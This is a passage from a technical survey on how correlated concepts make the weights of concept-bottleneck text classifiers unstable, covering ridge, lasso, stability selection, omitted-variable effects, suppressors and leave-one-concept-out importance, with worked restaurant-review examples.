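The most obvious reason concepts correlate is that some are synonyms. A language model asked for a long list of restaurant concepts is likely to produce "overpriced", "poor value" and "expensive menu", which describe much the same complaint. People who write such lists by hand can merge duplicates, but they would have to decide how different two complaints must be to be listed separately.

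Overlap between broader and narrower concepts is a subtler problem. "Substance use" covers "smoking status", which covers "has quit smoking", so a doctor's note that scores high on the narrowest concept also scores high on the other two. Such overlap can be severe even when no two concepts are strongly correlated. Suppose a vocabulary has four unrelated narrow concepts and one broad concept, and the plain average of the four narrow scores explains 95% of the variance in the broad score. The broad concept then has a correlation of only 0.49 with each narrow one, which looks harmless in a table of pairwise correlations. But the variance inflation factor (VIF) is 20 for the broad concept and 5.75 for each narrow one.

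Overall sentiment can also affect every score. Delighted reviewers tend to praise everything, and a scorer may give an enthusiastic review a high score for service that it barely mentions. If this gives every pair of concepts a correlation of r, the VIFs rise with the number of concepts but never exceed 1/(1 − r). With 20 concepts and r = 0.8, each VIF is about 4.8, which makes every weight's range 2.2 times as wide. Shared sentiment therefore widens the ranges of individual weights less than a few exact synonyms would.

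The classifier's design creates some of the overlap between concepts. CB-LLM's correction step, for example, sets the training score of every concept on the negative list to zero on every positive review. Suppose that half the reviews are negative, and that two of these concepts have uncorrelated scores among those reviews, each with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their correlation over the whole dataset is then 0.89. Nearly all of it comes from the label, and the two concepts may be unrelated in meaning.

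In the extreme case, one concept is an exact combination of others. If a vocabulary has separate yes/no concepts for "positive overall", "neutral overall" and "negative overall", and exactly one applies to each text, the three scores add up to 1. Adding any constant to all three weights and subtracting it from the intercept then leaves every logit unchanged. The VIFs are infinite, and the ellipsoid becomes an infinitely long cylinder.

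### More data does not narrow the range

Statisticians usually discuss correlated variables as a problem of sampling error, meaning how much the fitted weights would change with a new training set. For logistic regression with n training texts, the standard error of weight k is approximately √([H⁻¹]ₖₖ/n). The width of the Rashomon set depends on the same diagonal entry, [H⁻¹]ₖₖ, so correlated concepts inflate both. But increasing n shrinks the standard error without shrinking the half-width at a fixed tolerance.

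For the two concepts with a correlation of 0.95, the 95% confidence interval for each weight is about ±0.44 with 1,000 training texts and ±0.04 with 100,000. With a loss tolerance of 0.01, each weight can vary by ±1.01 in both cases. With 100,000 texts, the analyst knows almost exactly which split between the two concepts gives the lowest loss, but a classifier with a completely different split has a loss only 0.01 higher. A narrow confidence interval therefore does not show that another good classifier would have a similar weight. The two ranges coincide when the tolerance is about 1.92/n, the smallest difference in loss that n texts can reliably detect. If someone is willing to give up a fixed amount of performance, perhaps for a clearer explanation, the tolerance does not shrink as n grows.

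*Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated glass-forming liquids, distinguishes two ways in which correlated features make weights hard to interpret. First, the weights vary from one dataset to the next, though a larger sample reduces this variation. Second, similar features receive large weights of opposite sign, and this persists however large the sample is.

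In a later study of multiple linear regression, Sharma and colleagues tested both on two physics datasets. The first has 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features, used to predict the temperature below which each material loses its electrical resistance. The second has 40,000 simulated particles with 60 features, used to predict how far each particle moves. They first fitted the weights on 500 resampled training sets with only ten data points per feature. The weights' standard deviations across these sets were often at least as large as their average values. With 200 data points per feature, the standard deviations shrank substantially and the average weights hardly changed. The models also generalised well, with an R² of about 0.74 on both training and test data.

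Even so, closely related features had weights of opposite sign. The mean and geometric mean of a material's atomic masses are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but one had a positive weight and the other a negative one. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights in the model, although its VIF was around 10,000, which means the other 80 features could predict it almost perfectly.

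These are tables of physical measurements, but the mechanism requires only correlated inputs. In a linear regression on two concepts with a correlation of 0.95, where the first has a correlation of 0.60 with the label and the second 0.55, the best weights are 0.79 and −0.21. The second concept has a negative weight even though it is positively correlated with the label. This happens because the first concept already covers almost everything the second measures, and where the two differ, the first predicts the label better. If the concepts were "praises the food" and "praises the cooking", a reader of the explanation might wrongly conclude that praise for the cooking makes a positive label less likely.

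### Ridge shares the weight

Most final layers are trained with a penalty on the size of the weights. This penalty leads to a single set of weights, which can make them look better determined by the data than they are.

*Ridge* regression adds α times the sum of squared weights to the loss. If two concepts are exact duplicates, any two weights with the same total give the same predictions. Ridge splits the total equally because that minimizes the sum of squares. For concepts that are merely similar, it in effect adds α to every eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. This barely changes the weights along directions with large eigenvalues but strongly shrinks them along directions with small ones, such as the difference between two near-duplicates.

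The table applies ridge to the two concepts from the last example.

| α | Weight of the first concept | Weight of the second concept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.364 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | −0.12 | 0.363 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.358 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.352 |

The second weight changes sign as α grows, while the share of variance explained falls by about one percentage point. Someone choosing α by predictive performance could end up with almost any row of the table, depending on small differences in the validation data.

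Sharma and colleagues also found on their data that the pattern of weights can change drastically with α even when predictions stay essentially the same. They conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value of α for interpreting the weights. Ridge does make the weights more stable. They prove that as long as α lies well between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, a ridge version of the VIF cannot exceed 1/(4α), so an α of 0.025 keeps it at or below 10. The largest VIF stayed close to this limit on datasets as different as wine quality and the popularity of online news. But the stability comes from the penalty, and as α becomes very large, the weights become proportional to each concept's own correlation with the label, without accounting for the overlap between concepts.

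Equal sharing also affects how a reader ranks the concepts. Suppose a classifier gives price a total weight of 1.2 and food a weight of 1.0, but the vocabulary has two near-synonyms for price. Ridge gives each of them about 0.6, so food appears to be the most important concept.

### Lasso keeps one

*Lasso* instead penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. If two concepts are exact duplicates, weights of 1.0 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.3 and 0.7 give the same predictions and the same penalty. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves that lasso has no unique solution in this case, whereas any strictly convex penalty, such as ridge, gives identical variables identical weights. Software still returns one lasso solution, which can depend on details such as the order of the columns.

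When concepts are near-duplicates, the solution is usually unique, but small random differences in the training data can determine which concept the model keeps. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) give what they believe is the first proof of this long-observed behaviour. In their setup, an unobserved variable Z and an observed variable X₃ both affect the outcome, and Z has slightly more influence. The analyst also observes X₁ and X₂, two noisy copies of Z. For a restaurant review, Z could be how unpleasant the noise really was, and X₁ and X₂ could be the scores for "loud" and "hard to hold a conversation".

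As the penalty decreases from a very high value, variables enter the lasso model one at a time. Faletto and Bien prove that if the copies are almost identical and the sample is large, X₁ enters first and X₃ second with probability close to one half. By symmetry, X₂ enters first and X₃ second about as often. Once one copy is in the model, it explains most of what the other could, so the second copy has less to add than the weaker but unrelated X₃. The proof requires the copies to become more alike as the sample grows, and it applies only if Z's advantage over X₃ is small. If Z is much more important, both copies may enter before X₃.

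The *elastic net*, which Zou and Hastie introduced, combines the two penalties, with a strength of λ₁ for the absolute values and λ₂ for the squares. It still sets some weights to zero but tends to keep or drop correlated variables together. For two variables whose weights have the same sign, Zou and Hastie bound how far the weights β̂ᵢ and β̂ⱼ can differ:

|β̂ᵢ − β̂ⱼ| / Σ|y| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

Here ρ is the correlation between the variables, Σ|y| is the sum of the absolute outcomes, and the bound applies before a final rescaling step. As ρ approaches 1, the difference the bound allows between the weights shrinks to zero. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, shows that the bound also holds if the weights have opposite signs. The bound is very loose at ordinary correlations. In the ridge example with α = 0.1, the two weights differ by 0.33, while even a tighter version of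 the bound, based on the Euclidean length of y, would allow a difference of about 3.2.

None of these penalties uses evidence about which concept matters. When two concepts are near-synonyms, a ridge explanation lists both with moderate weights, while a lasso explanation lists one with a large weight. A reader could easily mistake these for different findings about restaurants, when the difference comes from the penalty.

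### When lasso selects the wrong concepts

Suppose that only a few concepts truly affect the label and the rest have a true weight of zero. One might hope that lasso would find the right ones, given enough data. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, show that whether it does depends on a property of the correlations called the *irrepresentable condition*. In the notation of Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, S is the set of relevant variables, X_S holds their scores, and every irrelevant variable Xₖ must satisfy

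|sign(β_S)ᵀ(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹X_SᵀXₖ| < 1

One can check this for a single irrelevant concept by regressing its scores on those of the relevant concepts, reversing the sign of each coefficient whose concept has a negative true weight, and adding up the coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose food and service are relevant, uncorrelated, and both have positive weights, while the irrelevant concept "a pleasant evening" has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. Lasso makes the weights of food and service slightly too small, which leaves some of their effect on the label unexplained. If the model contains only these two concepts, the unexplained part has a covariance with each of them equal to the strength of the penalty, and a covariance with "a pleasant evening" that is 1.2 times as large. Lasso leaves a concept out only if this covariance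 is no greater than the penalty, so it includes "a pleasant evening", and collecting more reviews does not change this.

If food and service had a correlation of 0.5, the regression coefficients would be 0.4 each and the condition would hold. It also holds for a single relevant concept with one near-duplicate, because the total is then their correlation, such as 0.95. In principle, with enough data, one can identify the right one of two synonyms. A broad concept that overlaps with several relevant ones can be harder to resolve, even though its pairwise correlations are lower.

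The condition has limited practical use for text. Checking it requires knowing which concepts are truly relevant, and these results assume linear regression with a true sparse model. Probably no short list of concepts generates a restaurant rating in that sense.

### Which concepts survive resampling

*Stability selection*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced, measures how far a selection depends on the particular training data:

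1. Draw a random half of the training texts.
2. Run the selection method on that half and record which concepts it keeps.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Report the concepts that the method kept in more than a set share of the runs, typically between 60% and 90%.

This takes little compute for a concept-based classifier with a fixed scorer, because the concept scores stay the same and only the final layer needs refitting.

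Meinshausen and Bühlmann also bound the expected number of irrelevant variables that pass the selection threshold. With p candidates, an average of q selected per run, and a threshold of π, that number is at most q²/((2π − 1)p). For a vocabulary of 476 concepts, the size CB-LLM uses for DBpedia, and a threshold of 90%, keeping the bound at or below one would mean selecting no more than about 19 concepts per run. The bound assumes that the irrelevant variables are statistically interchangeable, which is unlikely in a vocabulary full of synonyms and subtopics, although it held up well in their tests on real data.

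In one of those tests, they took 4,088 gene measurements from 115 samples of bacteria and shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed the shuffled genes' relation to the outcome. Three of the six intact genes stood out in an ordinary lasso, and at least four stood out with stability selection. All six stood out when they also varied each gene's penalty at random between runs, which they call the *randomised lasso*. They prove that this method can find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The proof requires that no small group of variables is close to collinear, so the method helps more with broad concepts than with near-synonyms.

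Near-synonyms can keep an important concept out of the report, because different runs select different ones. If "overpriced", "poor value" and "expensive menu" are each selected in a third of the runs, none of them reaches a 60% threshold, and the report omits price even though every run selected one of the three. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations of 100 variables, ten of which were noisy copies of the most important hidden signal. Any one of the copies would have been the best single predictor, but they were selected less often than many variables with weaker effects.

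Their remedy is to group correlated variables first and count the runs in which at least one member of a group is selected. In the price example, this would be 100% of runs. They then replace the group with the average of its members, which also improves prediction because averaging several noisy copies cancels some of the noise. With concepts, an analyst can form the groups using both the concepts' names and the correlations between their scores.

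Stability selection cannot show that a concept it selects is irreplaceable. If two near-synonyms have a fixed correlation below 1, the lasso solution converges as the training set grows, and eventually the lasso selects the same concepts on every half of the data. A concept can then be selected in 100% of the runs even though replacing it with its synonym would barely raise the loss.

### Sparse layers and greedy vocabularies

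CB-LLM's sparse final layer is an example of this kind of selection. The sparsity penalty hardly changed its accuracy on AG News or film reviews, as expected if many of the removed concepts had close substitutes among those that remained. A zero weight in such a layer means that the classifier does not use the concept, but the concept may still be related to the label and may predict it as well as the concepts that stayed.

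The number of alternatives grows quickly. Suppose the best final layer gives a weight of 0.5 to each of ten concepts, and each concept has an unused near-synonym with a correlation of 0.95. Apart from these pairs, the concepts are uncorrelated. With h = 0.2 as before, moving one concept's weight to its synonym raises the log-loss by 0.0025, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows up to four such swaps at once. Counting the original, this gives 386 lists of ten concepts.

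When a system adds concepts one at a time, their order also affects which ones it keeps. Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and correlations of 0.60 and 0.59 with the label, and the system keeps a new concept only if it raises R² by at least 0.02. The first concept alone explains 36.0% of the variance, the second alone explains 34.8%, and the two together explain 36.4%. The system keeps whichever it tries first and rejects the other, which would add at most 1.6 percentage points. A concept uncorrelated with both, with a correlation of only 0.2 with the label, would add 4 points and be kept.

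Text Bottleneck Models use a rule of this kind, though they measure improvement differently, and the order in which concepts are added depends on what GPT-4 generates. If it generates "menu variety" before "limited menu", the second may never enter the vocabulary. The reverse could happen in a run that shows GPT-4 different misclassified texts. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that forward selection, the classical version of this procedure, needs its own condition on the correlations to find the right variables reliably. Stability selection also works here, but each run would have to generate the concepts again, which takes far more computation than refitting a final layer.

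## What happens to the other weights when a concept is added or removed

Adding a concept to a classifier or removing one usually changes the weights of the other concepts. For a linear model, a short derivation shows how much the weights change and how much accuracy the model loses.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose a linear regression predicts a star rating y from two concepts, with all three variables scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

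y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + e

The error e is uncorrelated with both concepts. If the concepts have a correlation of ρ, the best linear prediction of x₂ from x₁ is ρx₁. We can therefore write x₂ = ρx₁ + u, where u is the part of the second concept that the first cannot predict. Its variance is 1 − ρ². Substituting this into the regression gives

y = (β₁ + β₂ρ)x₁ + β₂u + e

Neither u nor e is correlated with x₁, so a regression on concept 1 alone gives it a weight of β₁ + β₂ρ. Deleting concept 2 therefore changes the weight of concept 1 by β₂ρ and reduces the explained variance by β₂²(1 − ρ²), the variance of β₂u.

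Suppose two concepts each have a weight of 0.5 and their correlation is 0.95. Deleting one raises the other's weight from 0.5 to 0.975, while the explained variance falls only from 0.975 to 0.951. If the correlation were 0.5, the weight would rise to 0.75, but the explained variance would fall from 0.75 to 0.56. The deletions that change the remaining weights the most therefore often have little effect on accuracy.

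Econometricians call β₂ρ the *omitted-variable bias*. The name fits when the goal is to estimate β₁, but it can mislead for a classifier, because the first concept's best weight is 0.5 when the model includes the second concept and 0.975 when it doesn't.

With more concepts, deleting concept k changes the weight of each remaining concept j by βₖ times j's coefficient in a regression of k on all the remaining concepts. In the earlier example, four unrelated narrow concepts together explain 95% of a broad concept's variance, and each has a coefficient of 0.49 in that regression. If the broad concept has a weight of 0.8, deleting it adds 0.39 to each narrow concept's weight and lowers the model's explained variance by 0.032.

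Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, tested the effect of omitted variables on Amazon reviews. They described each review by whether it contained words from each of ten dictionary categories, such as internet slang. They simulated each review's number of "helpful" votes as a linear function of the ten categories plus noise, so they knew every category's true effect. They estimated one category's effect at a time, including between two and nine of the others. The estimates moved closer to the true effects as they included more categories.

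These are estimates of causal effects, not the weights of a concept classifier, but the categories overlapped as they do in real reviews. The simulation also had a complete list of what determines the outcome, which real ratings lack. Without such a list, adding another concept could still change the weights, no matter how many are already included.

### How a weight changes sign

In the restaurant data, suppose that praise for the food has a correlation of 0.6 with the rating, overall positive tone has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. On its own, food has a weight of 0.60. With tone in the model, the standard formula for two standardised predictors gives

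β_food = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = −0.29

β_tone = (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 1.05

Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give a rule for two positively correlated predictors that both correlate positively with the outcome. The weaker predictor gets a negative weight if the correlation between the predictors exceeds the weaker predictor's correlation with the outcome divided by the stronger predictor's. Here that ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the predictors correlate at 0.85, so food gets a negative weight. If they correlated at exactly 0.75, food would have a weight of zero.

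The negative weight means that among reviews with the same tone, those with more praise for the food tend to have slightly lower ratings. One plausible reason is that a review with glowing praise for the food but only a moderately warm tone probably complains about something else. The weight also accurately describes the classifier's arithmetic, since raising a review's food score without changing its tone score would lower the predicted rating.

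Despite the negative food weight, the classifier on average predicts higher ratings for reviews that praise the food. When the food score rises by one standard deviation, the tone score rises by 0.85 on average, so the predicted rating changes by −0.29 + 0.85 × 1.05, or about +0.60. Better food would presumably also make reviewers warmer in general, and a weight that holds tone fixed leaves that effect out, so the negative weight doesn't suggest that the restaurant would get better ratings by cooking worse.

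Epidemiologists have argued over a similar case for years. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, simulated 1,000 men whose birth weight, current weight and blood pressure were all positively correlated. Men with a high birth weight had blood pressure 2.49 mmHg higher on average than the others, but 2.94 mmHg lower after adjustment for current weight. Whether the adjustment is right depends on which variables affect which, and the correlations don't show that. A low birth weight may affect blood pressure partly through adult weight, just as good food may affect a rating partly through the tone of the review.

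A concept can have a large weight even if it is uncorrelated with the label. Suppose a tone score reflects both the reviewer's satisfaction and their fondness for superlatives, and that this fondness is unrelated to the rating. The final layer can then use a concept such as "uses superlatives" to subtract the stylistic part of the tone score. Statisticians call such a variable a *suppressor*. In one of Nickerson and Brown's examples, the first predictor has a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome and 0.60 with the second predictor, which is uncorrelated with the outcome. The two predictors' weights are 0.69 and −0.41, and adding the second raises the explained variance from 19% to 30%.

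Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that even the best possible linear classifier can give a suppressor an arbitrarily large weight compared with an informative feature. They list SHAP among the many explanation methods that also assign importance to suppressors, so replacing the weights with SHAP values would not help. They also warn against treating a large importance for a protected attribute, such as gender, as proof that a model bases its decisions on it, because the model may be using the attribute to remove irrelevant variation from other features. An auditor who finds a large weight on "mentions women" in a hate-speech classifier therefore needs further evidence before concluding that the classifier bases its decisions on that concept.

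### Adding a near-synonym, a broader concept or an irrelevant one

If a new concept is a near-synonym of an existing one and correlates equally well with the label, the two split the weight. For example, a concept that has a correlation of 0.6 with the rating gets a weight of 0.6 on its own. If we add a synonym that has a correlation of 0.95 with that concept, each gets 0.31. With four such synonyms, each of the five concepts gets 0.125, so the total weight barely changes.

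The weight is split evenly only because both concepts correlate equally with the label. Under Nickerson and Brown's rule, two concepts with a correlation of 0.95 get weights of opposite sign if one's correlation with the label is less than 95% of the other's, for example 0.56 against 0.60. For closer synonyms, an even smaller difference is enough to produce opposite signs.

Adding a broader concept can lower several weights at once. Suppose food and service are uncorrelated and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the rating. A new concept, "a pleasant evening", has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Whether adding it lowers their weights depends on how strongly it correlates with the rating.

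| Correlation of "a pleasant evening" with the rating | Its weight | Weights of food and service | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the model | – | 0.50 each | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 each | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.29 each | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.07 each | 0.64 |
| 0.85 | 0.89 | −0.04 each | 0.72 |

In the second row, the broad concept has the highest correlation with the rating but a weight of zero, because food and service already account for all of that correlation. In the fourth row, food and service have almost no weight, although the reviews and ratings have not changed. The broad concept might take this much weight from them because it also reflects ambiance and price, or because it measures food and service more reliably than the food and service scores do. The weights alone do not distinguish these explanations.

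An irrelevant concept is harmless in a linear model only if it is unrelated to the other concepts as well as to the label. Its weight is then zero in the whole population, though in a sample of 250 texts it would typically be about 0.05 above or below zero. If the concept is unrelated to the label but correlated with a useful concept, it becomes a suppressor and raises the useful concept's weight.

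Adding concepts can leave accuracy almost unchanged, so accuracy is a poor guide to how the other weights change. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a text classifier that learns its own concepts. Going from 10 to 50 concepts hardly affected classification performance, but beyond 20 the concepts became less distinct from one another and less meaningful. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tested an image classifier without the filter that removes concepts too similar to others. Accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, was 86.42% with 151 concepts, compared with 86.33% with 147 when a different filter was off. Neither comparison shows how far the weights of the original concepts moved.

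### Why logistic weights change even for unrelated concepts

Adding a concept to a logistic final layer can change the existing weights even when the new concept is unrelated to every concept already in the model. Statisticians call this property *non-collapsibility*.

Suppose the logit for recommending a restaurant is −1 + 2 × food + 2 × service. Food is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 otherwise. Service is +1 in half the reviews that praise the food and −1 in the other half, and it is split the same way among the reviews that don't. This gives the following recommendation probabilities.

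| | No praise for the food | Praise for the food |
|---|---|---|
| Service praised | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Service criticised | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| All reviews | 38.9% | 61.1% |

Within each of the first two rows, praise for the food raises the logit by 2. A classifier without the service concept can use only the last row, where the logit rises from −0.45 to +0.45, so its weight for food is 0.90. The weight falls by more than half because the last row averages probabilities, and the curve that converts logits to probabilities is flat at both ends. In a linear regression, removing service would not have changed the weight of food.

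*Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives a milder example from medicine. A treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 5 (a logistic weight of 1.61) in each of two equally large groups of patients, but by only 4.1 (a weight of 1.41) when the analysis ignores the groups. The gap grows as the omitted variable matters more, as *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) illustrates. In the restaurant example, if service had a weight of 1 instead of 2, deleting it would lower the weight of food from 2 to 1.60. If service had a weight of 4, the weight of food would drop to 0.16.

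Raw weights from logistic classifiers with different vocabularies are hard to compare because the classifier that predicts better tends to have larger weights throughout. Omitting a concept unrelated to the others shrinks all of their weights by roughly the same factor, so their relative sizes are safer to compare. *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a paper on the geometry of epidemiological measures, cautions that a change in an estimate after adding a variable can combine three causes: confounding (here, the overlap with the omitted concept), a real difference in effect between groups, and non-collapsibility. A change in one concept's weight after another concept is added therefore doesn't prove that the two overlap.

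Non-collapsibility does not affect differences in probability. In the table, praise for the food raises the probability of a recommendation by 22.2 percentage points, both in each service row and overall. To compare two vocabularies, an analyst can report, for each concept, the average change in predicted probability when its score goes from absent to present. Overlap between concepts still affects this figure.

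Non-collapsibility also means that a larger standard error doesn't always make a test less powerful. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) explains that adding a useful variable makes another variable's weight less precise, but can make a test of whether that weight is zero more powerful. The test can gain power because the weight itself moves further from zero.

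### Zeroing, refitting and regenerating

"Removing a concept" can mean three different operations, which affect the other weights differently. Explanation methods differ in the same way. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fits 26 of them into one framework, in which each method simulates removing features. Some substitute a neutral value, some average over possible values, and others train separate models.

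A concept can be removed from a concept-based classifier in three ways. The simplest is to set the concept's score to zero in the finished classifier, which removes its contribution to each text's logit and leaves the other weights unchanged. The second is to delete the concept and refit the final layer, so the other weights can adjust. The third is to rerun the whole procedure for generating concepts without the deleted one.

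The table applies all three to the pair of concepts with weights of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.95. The last row covers the case where the system generates a new concept that has a correlation of 0.95 with both the deleted concept and the one that stayed.

| Operation | Weight of the concept that stays | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| Zeroing after training | 0.5 | 0.725 |
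| Refitting the final layer | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Regenerating the vocabulary | 0.74 (the new concept gets 0.24) | 0.956 |

Setting the concept's weight to zero lowers explained variance by 0.25, while removing the concept and refitting the other weights lowers it by 0.024, about a tenth as much. In a linear regression, the ratio of the two drops equals the variance inflation factor. A large drop after zeroing therefore shows that this classifier relies on the concept, but another classifier may do nearly as well without it.

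Setting a concept's score to zero can also shift the average logit. In the restaurant data from the start, the average food score is 0.6 and classifier A gives food a weight of 1.0, so setting every food score to zero lowers the average logit from 1.2 to 0.6. Some labels would change only because of this overall drop. Setting every food score to the average of 0.6 instead keeps the average logit at 1.2.

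Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from their Yelp classifier to make it fairer, since what counts as overpriced varies between people and places. They did this without refitting, either by setting the concept's output to zero in the concept layer or by deleting its weights. In one review, a customer was shocked by the prices but loved the lobster tails. The classifier labelled the review negative before the removal and positive afterwards, when Sun and colleagues describe "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" as dominating the prediction. The weights and contributions of these two concepts had not changed, but the contribution that had outweighed them was gone.

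Refitting the final layer could undo part of such a removal. If the vocabulary also contains "poor value", the omitted-variable formula implies that the new layer would probably give it some of the weight that "overpriced" had. This shift helps show whether "overpriced" is replaceable, but it also lets price keep affecting the label. Anyone who wants to prevent that would have to remove the whole group of price concepts.

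It also matters when a concept is zeroed. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) both include a lemma that, with a linear final layer, training with a concept set to zero is equivalent to training without it. A score that is zero for every text adds nothing to any logit, so the best weights for the other concepts are the same either way. Zeroing a concept before training is therefore a form of refitting, even though it sounds like what Sun and colleagues did.

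None of this removes what a trained scorer has already learned. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) notes that zeroing a concept's weights and cutting its dimension out of a network have the same effect on the output. The paper predicts that cutting out the dimension will still leave traces of the concept in the remaining dimensions. Similarly, in a classifier whose concept layer learned all of its concepts together, the score for "amazing flavors" may still carry some information about price after price is removed.

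Regenerating the vocabulary has the least predictable effect. In a Text Bottleneck Model without "overpriced", more of the misclassified texts would complain about price. GPT-4 uses these texts to propose new concepts, so it might well propose "poor value" next, which would bring price back into the explanation.

### What leave-one-concept-out importance measures

Refitting also provides a way to score a concept's importance. *Leave-one-concept-out importance*, which statisticians know as LOCO (for "leave one covariate out"), is the increase in average loss on held-out texts when someone retrains the classifier without the concept:

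LOCOₖ = average over texts of [L(f₋ₖ(x), y) − L(f(x), y)]

Here f is the full classifier and f₋ₖ is the one retrained without concept k. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) show in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* that, for a linear regression with squared loss, this quantity equals the squared weight times the variance in concept k that the other variables leave unexplained. With standardised concepts, it is βₖ²(1 − Rₖ²), which is the squared weight divided by the variance inflation factor. It is also the loss of explained variance in the omitted-variable formula.

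For the pair with weights of 0.5, each concept has a LOCO score of 0.024, but leaving out both lowers the explained variance by the full 0.975. Each concept scores close to zero because the other can replace it, so a reader who saw only the two scores might delete both as unimportant. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) explains this by splitting a correlated variable's usefulness into a part of its own and a part it shares with other variables, of which LOCO measures only the first.

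According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), if both models are the best possible predictors, a nonzero LOCO score shows that the feature carries information about the label that all the other features together do not. With log-loss, a score of exactly zero shows that it carries no such information. Neither result shows how well the concept alone would predict the label, which requires the opposite measure, called *keep-one-in* in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025). In the example of food and tone, food alone explains 36% of the variance in ratings but adds only 2.3 percentage points to what tone explains.

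The most direct remedy is to score correlated concepts as a group. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) recommends leaving out correlated variables together. For a restaurant classifier, this means deleting "overpriced", "poor value" and "expensive menu" together and refitting once. The same paper also objects that a retrained model is a different model, which makes the comparison questionable. This objection matters when the goal is to explain one classifier already in use, but much less when the question is whether an equally good classifier could do without the concept.

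*Conditional feature importance*, as *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines it, keeps the original classifier and shuffles a feature's values in a way that preserves their relationship with the other features but breaks their link with the label. Near-synonyms also get importance scores close to zero, because a concept's shuffled values have to stay close to its synonym's values. In the example, squared error would increase by 0.049 for each concept, twice the LOCO score.

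Shapley values can average a concept's LOCO score over all possible smaller vocabularies, with a refit for each. Each concept in the example then gets 0.488, half of the 0.975 they explain together. But Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that this does not solve the correlation problem. If an important variable has many exact duplicates, each one's value is close to zero. A variable with no effect of its own can have a large value if it duplicates variables that do. Estimating these values accurately may also take thousands of refits.

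Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing a variable's LOCO score by the part of its variance that the other variables leave unexplained. In a linear model this returns the squared weight, 0.25 for each concept in the example, so the result is unstable in the same way as the weight. Their 2021 paper proposes a more ambitious correction, which estimates what the LOCO score would be if the variable were independent of all the others. This requires predictions for combinations that rarely occur, such as a room that was loud but easy to talk in, so the estimates can be poor.

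Neither the Yelp experiment nor the study that varied the number of concepts reports both the accuracy and the remaining weights before and after a change. With a fixed scorer, measuring both would take little computation. Deleting each of the 476 concepts that CB-LLM uses on DBpedia in turn would take 476 refits of a linear layer. Deleting every pair would take 113,050 refits, so in practice an analyst would choose groups to delete based on the concepts' names and correlations.

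## Different vocabularies with similar accuracy

After one concept is deleted, the remaining concepts can take over its weight. A new vocabulary may include few of the old concepts, and a language model rarely writes the same list of concepts twice.

### Generating the list again

The clearest early case is the image classifier in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. GPT-3 lists each class's most important features, the things commonly seen nearby and the broader categories the class belongs to. The system runs each prompt twice and merges the answers to reduce randomness. It then drops concepts that are too long, too similar to a class name or another concept, or hard to detect in the images. A sparse final layer keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

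A second run of this procedure produced 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% over three training runs with the original list. The gap, about 30 of 50,000 test images, is hardly larger than the standard deviation between the three runs (0.05 points). The paper compares the two classifiers' explanations for two random images, and they differed in both concepts and weights. For one image, though, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important in both classifiers, but with different contributions. Two images are too few to show how large the difference typically is.

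The same paper also compares weights on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. With all the filters on, the vocabulary had 142 concepts and accuracy was 86.26%. With no filters, it had 177 concepts and accuracy was 86.56%. For the class "automobile", the filtered classifier gave the largest weights to four wheels and a steering wheel, while the unfiltered one gave them to "cars", "car" and "a car", which only restate the class name.

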